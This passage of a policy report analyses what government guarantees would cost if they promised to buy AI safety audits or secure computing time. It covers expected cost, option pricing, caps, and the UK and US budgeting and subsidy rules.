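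However, private auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as government institutes and AI companies, and a guaranteed fee would help them compete with both. If a government guaranteed enough work to double auditors' pay, some of the new recruits might come from its own institute. At least in the first few years, it might get more audits by giving its institute a larger budget and a legal right of access than by guaranteeing private firms' income.

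## What a guarantee for audits or computing time would cost

A purchase guarantee lets an auditing firm sell its time to the state when private orders are scarce, without obliging it to do so when they aren't. Traders call the right to sell at a fixed price a put option. Whoever grants the option loses money when prices or orders fall and gains nothing when they rise, so private sellers of such options charge a fee, but governments that offer price floors usually don't.

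The Australian government guaranteed wheat farmers a minimum price for ten seasons from 1979. It paid out in only one season, but the guarantee protected farmers against low prices in all ten. *Underwriting Assistance to the Australian Wheat Industry* (Bardsley and Cashin, 1990) uses the Black–Scholes formula, a standard method of pricing options, to estimate what farmers would have had to pay for the same protection.

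Before offering a guarantee, a government needs to know the expected cost, which is the average of the possible payments weighted by their likelihood. It also needs to know the maximum exposure, which is the most it could owe. HM Treasury's *Contingent Liability Approval Framework* (2023) requires officials to describe the maximum as unlimited if no law or contract limits it, even if they have estimated a reasonable worst case.

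### Twenty audits a year

Suppose the government promises auditing firms 20 orders a year at £500,000 each and buys any of the 20 that private customers don't. The fee is slightly above the top of the estimated range for the simplest kind of frontier audit. Private customers are equally likely to order 5, 12 or 25 audits.

| Private orders | Audits the state buys | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
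| 5 | 15 | £7.5m |
| 12 | 8 | £4m |
| 25 | 0 | £0 |

The expected cost is £11.5m ÷ 3, or about £3.8m a year. If there were no private orders, the state would pay £10m a year. Over five years, the expected cost is about £19m and the maximum is £50m.

As with American crop payments, estimating the cost from the average forecast gives too low a figure, because the five surplus orders in a good year don't reduce the state's bill in a bad one. Private customers order 14 audits on average, so this method would have the state buying six for £3m.

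The state could instead spend £3.8m a year ordering audits directly. That would buy seven or eight audits a year, the same as the average under the guarantee, but the guarantee pays for 15 when auditors are short of work and none when they are busy.

This timing is valuable if it leads firms to hire. Suppose they would keep enough staff for 12 audits a year without the guarantee and for 20 with it. The guarantee would then add 15 audits in the bad year and eight in each of the other years. Private customers would pay for all eight in the good year, so the state would spend an average of about £371,000 per additional audit, less than the £500,000 fee. If firms would have kept staff for 20 audits anyway, only the audits that the state buys are additional, and it pays the full fee for each.

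In *A method for evaluating supply response to price underwriting*, Fraser (1988) calculated that the Australian wheat guarantee increased supply only slightly. Auditing firms might respond more strongly, since their main investment is in staff they can't be sure of keeping busy, but nobody has tested this.

### Ten million hours of computing time

A guarantee for computing time could cover only the price. Suppose the government promises the operator of a secure data centre $2.00 per chip-hour for 10m chip-hours a year, about what 1,140 chips provide running continuously. The operator sells the hours to its own customers, and the government pays the difference when the market price is below $2.00.

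| Market price | Chance | Payment per hour | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| $1.50 | 30% | $0.50 | $5m |
| $1.00 | 20% | $1.00 | $10m |

The expected cost is 0.3 × $5m + 0.2 × $10m = $3.5m a year. The worst of these cases costs $10m, but the maximum exposure is $20m, because the price could in theory fall to zero.

The average market price in this example is $1.90, ten cents below the floor. If the three possible prices were $3.00, $1.00 and $0.50, with the same probabilities, the average would still be $1.90 but the expected cost would be $6m. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a floor more expensive even when the average forecast stays the same. H100 rental prices have fallen by more than half since 2023, so a wide range of prices is realistic.

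If the planned futures contracts on chip rentals attract enough trading, officials could use their prices to value a floor instead of inventing probabilities. The version of the Black–Scholes formula for futures uses the futures price, the floor, the interest rate, the time remaining and the price's volatility, which is roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. With a futures price of $2.40, an interest rate of 4% and volatility of 25%, a floor of $2.00 on an hour one year ahead is worth about seven cents. At 50% volatility, it is worth 25 cents. With the same futures price and 50% volatility, a floor on an hour three years ahead is worth 49 cents, or $4.9m for 10m hours. The formula assumes that prices move smoothly, so it may understate the cost if a new generation of chips makes rental prices drop suddenly.

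### If the state has to take the hours

The state could have to pay much more if it promised to buy the hours. At a market price of $2.50, the operator sells to other customers. At $1.50 or $1.00, it sells all 10m hours to the state for $20m. The chance of a low price is 50%, so expected spending is $10m a year.

The state gets computing time in return, worth $15m or $10m at those market prices. If it can resell every hour, or use it in place of an hour it would have bought anyway, the expected net cost is $3.5m, the same as for the top-up. If it can use only half the hours and the rest go to waste, the cost is $6.75m. If it can't use any, the cost is the full $10m.

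These figures assume that the operator sells every hour when the price is $2.50. If customers used only 69% of the hours, the average in Zhu's study, the state would have to buy the other 3.1m hours in a good year for $6.2m, and its expected spending would rise to $13.1m. A top-up paid only on hours sold would cost about $2.4m, because the state wouldn't pay for unused hours. The operator would then bear the cost of idle time, which might be the risk that kept it from building in the first place.

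### Limiting the bill

Private customers may also put off buying once the state is ready to pay. For example, a developer that would have bought its own audit might wait to see if the state has any left over. If three developers do this every year, the expected cost of the audit guarantee rises from £3.8m to £4.8m, with no extra audits.

A volume cap would limit how much the state could lose this way. If the state agreed to buy at most ten audits a year, the expected cost would be £3m and the maximum £5m. The three waiting developers would then add only about £0.3m. But in the year with five private orders, the firms would sell 15 audits instead of 20. Firms worry most about such years when deciding how many people to hire, so a tight cap could defeat the purpose of the guarantee.

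Auditors have less reason to look for customers if the state will pay them the same fee as private customers. HM Treasury advises departments to leave part of any loss with the party best able to control the risk. The state could pay £400,000 for an unsold audit, so that a firm loses £100,000 each time it fails to find a private customer, but a small firm might not survive several years of such losses.

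The government may also set the fee too high, because it doesn't know what a careful audit costs. It could ask firms to bid, as Britain does with offshore wind, but an auction on price alone would favour careless auditors, as it would have in Gujarat. If three of the 15 audits bought in a bad year were worthless, the state would pay £625,000 for each useful one.

Rechecks would make careless work riskier for the auditor. Rerunning the tests from four audits a year at £50,000 each would cost £200,000 and take scarce specialists away from doing audits. For secure computing, the government would need to inspect sites and measure how reliably the machines run. Stricter tests would deter some operators.

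Officials would have to choose which developers to audit and check that audits reported as unsold really were. Without that check, an auditor and a developer could cancel a private order, let the state pay for the same audit and share the savings. A team of six officials costing £80,000 each would add £480,000 a year, even in years when the state bought nothing.

A declining floor makes it easier for the government to stop paying for computing time. Suppose the market price of an hour on one chip falls to $1.00 and stays there for four years. A fixed floor of $2.00 would cost $10m a year, or $40m in total. A floor that started at $2.00 and fell by 20% a year would cost about $19m, with almost nothing due in the fourth year. But an operator selling one hour of a chip's time in each of the four years could then count on only $5.90 in total, instead of $8.00, so a bank would lend it less.

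An end date limits the total cost, but firms will plan for it. If it takes a year to train an auditor, a firm that doubts private demand will stop hiring at least a year before the guarantee ends. Firms will also lobby for an extension, and by then they will have more staff whose jobs depend on getting one. A government could reduce this pressure by publishing in advance what level of private orders would justify renewal, though firms might then hold orders back to qualify.

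### How Britain budgets for such promises

In Britain, a department would need the Treasury's consent for an audit guarantee, because it would be a new kind of contingent liability. If the maximum exposure over the scheme's life exceeded £10m, the department would normally have to complete a full checklist covering the expected cost, the worst case and the reasons for taking the risk. The five-year scheme, at £50m, would exceed that threshold. A one-year trial with a maximum of exactly £10m would need only the checklist's summary section.

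The checklist also requires an estimate of the chance that the state will have to pay anything. In the audit example, the state pays in two years out of three on average. If each year's orders are independent, the chance of five years without a payment is 1 in 243. The Treasury might therefore ask the department to include the guarantee in its ordinary spending plans.

Parliament normally gets 14 sitting days to examine a contingent liability above £300,000 before the department takes it on, unless a law already authorises it or it is part of the department's normal business. Departments can wrongly class a liability as normal business. Parallel Parliament's *National Savings & Investments* (2025) reproduces a ministerial statement about liabilities that the state savings bank had at first classed this way.

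The department would usually have to pay from its existing budget. According to HM Treasury's *Balance Sheet Framework* (2026), a reasonable worst case doesn't normally qualify for money from the central reserve. The department would therefore have to find £7.5m in a bad year, about twice the expected cost. It normally couldn't save fees from good years to pay for bad ones, and the Treasury discourages separate funds because they tie up money that the government could use elsewhere. Auditing firms would therefore depend on the department's budget each year, whereas the makers of pneumococcal vaccine could rely on money backed by the World Bank.

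The Treasury also expects departments to charge for guarantees, usually enough to cover the expected cost. For the audit guarantee, that would be about £192,000 for each of the 20 audits. At that price, the guarantee would insure firms without subsidising them. Some firms might still want it, since no private insurer is likely to offer the same cover. A department that wanted to raise auditors' average income would have to argue for a lower charge and show why the guarantee was better than spending the same money directly.

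Departments have sometimes made such promises without a good idea of their cost. A year after the Treasury introduced stricter controls in 2017, it found that more than half of the new contingent liabilities had no credible estimate of expected loss. The audit guarantee would be tiny compared with the government's existing commitments. UKGI, the state's corporate finance agency, put their expected cost at £268bn in March 2025, mostly for nuclear decommissioning and medical negligence, in its *Annual Report on the UK Government's Contingent Liabilities 2026*.

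### How the United States budgets for them

American agencies record the cost of loans and loan guarantees when they make them, not when borrowers default. A 1990 law requires them to estimate the net cost over the whole life of the loan in present value, which gives less weight to later payments (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Under the same method, an agency would record about $15.6m at the start of a five-year version of the computing guarantee, assuming a 4% interest rate. The law leaves out administrative costs (Congressional Research Service, 2012), so the agency would have to budget for its staff separately.

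These rules probably wouldn't apply to a price floor, however. The White House budget office's credit policies for agencies cover direct loans, loan guarantees and loan insurance (OMB, 2025), and a top-up on the price of computing time doesn't guarantee anyone's debt.

The agency would instead have to comply with the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits officials from committing more money than Congress has provided. A contingent liability is too uncertain for an agency to record as a firm obligation, according to Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law*. But an agency that ignores the liability could break the law when the payment falls due. GAO has objected to open-ended promises to cover a contractor's losses, because nobody can know the maximum cost when signing the contract.

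GAO once suggested limiting such payments to the money the agency had left when the loss occurred. Critics said this made the promise illusory because the agency might have nothing left, and GAO agreed. An auditing firm or data-centre operator should be equally wary of a guarantee "subject to available funds".

A safer contract would state a maximum payment, which is $20m a year for the computing guarantee. Congress could then provide up to $100m for five years, or pass a law that lets the agency sign before the money is available. Setting aside the maximum would take more than six times the $15.6m the agency would record under the credit rules, even though the expected payments were the same. An agency with a fixed budget might therefore prefer a smaller guarantee or an ordinary contract for computing time.

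The $15.6m would also leave out the cost of bearing risk. *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk*, from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), points out that deficits tend to be larger than expected when the economy is weak and people can least afford to cover them. A "fair-value" estimate includes what private investors would charge for taking that risk, which can turn an apparent profit into a loss. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* projects that guarantees by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac will save the government $12.5bn under the usual rules but cost it $3.9bn at fair value. Falkenheim's *Fair-Value Budgeting* (2021) describes fair value as the more comprehensive measure.

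The British Treasury instead tells departments to treat a 1% chance of losing £100m and a 10% chance of losing £10m as equally costly. That seems reasonable for a small audit scheme, but less so for a large guarantee on computing prices from a government that also owns shares in AI chip companies. A slump in AI could trigger the guarantee and reduce the value of the shares at the same time.

### Subsidy rules

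A British guarantee might also count as a subsidy. The *Subsidy Control Act 2022* lists guarantees and government purchases as possible forms of subsidy. The Department for Business and Trade's *Subsidy Control rules* (2025) count support as a subsidy if it uses public money, gives selected firms an advantage they couldn't get on the market, and could affect competition, investment or trade. A department that buys 20 audits it needs at a competitive price probably isn't giving a subsidy, but a free right to sell unwanted audits to the state is much more likely to be one.

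The rules ban subsidies that guarantee debts or liabilities for an unlimited amount or an indefinite period. It isn't clear that this would cover a promise to buy audits, but a cap and an end date would avoid the question. Public authorities also can't make a subsidy conditional on using British goods or services, so a price floor for computing time couldn't require operators to install British chips. That might disappoint ministers who hoped to support chip designers at the same time.

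Subsidies shouldn't normally pay for things that firms would have funded themselves. It would be hard to show that firms wouldn't fund ordinary AI assurance in Britain without a subsidy, because the market is already growing quickly. It would be easier to show this for a secure testing facility that no private customer was willing to pay for.

Small subsidies are exempt from most of the rules, but the limit is £315,000 per recipient over three financial years, less than the price of one audit in the example. A public authority must normally refer a subsidy above £25m to an advisory unit in the competition regulator. The unit has 30 working days to publish its opinion, which the authority can ignore. The government would have to refer the audit guarantee if one firm could receive the whole £50m, but referral would be optional if four firms could receive at most £12.5m each. These examples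 count the full payment as subsidy, although the state would also receive an audit.

Rivals generally have a month after the government publishes details of a subsidy to challenge it in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which can order the government to recover the money. An auditor that wins a guarantee therefore has some reason to wait before hiring. The government can later extend a scheme by up to six years without a new assessment, so a five-year guarantee could last 11 years. An exemption for national security might cover secure computing, but probably not most AI audits.

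The European Union is stricter about advance approval. Its member states generally need the European Commission's permission to give state aid, unless the aid fits an exemption. The law firm CMS's *Expert Guide to the UK Subsidy Control Rules* notes that both systems define "enterprise" broadly. In Britain, the term can include charities and universities that sell services, so a non-profit auditor wouldn't automatically fall outside the rules.

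The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies covers "any form of income or price support" that benefits particular firms or industries. It applies to goods, so another country could complain about a price floor for chips or for devices that verify what a data centre is doing. Audits and computing time are services, and the *Guidance on the UK's international subsidy control commitments* lists a separate agreement for those. That agreement has much weaker rules on subsidies, so a guarantee for either would probably face more legal difficulty at home than abroad.
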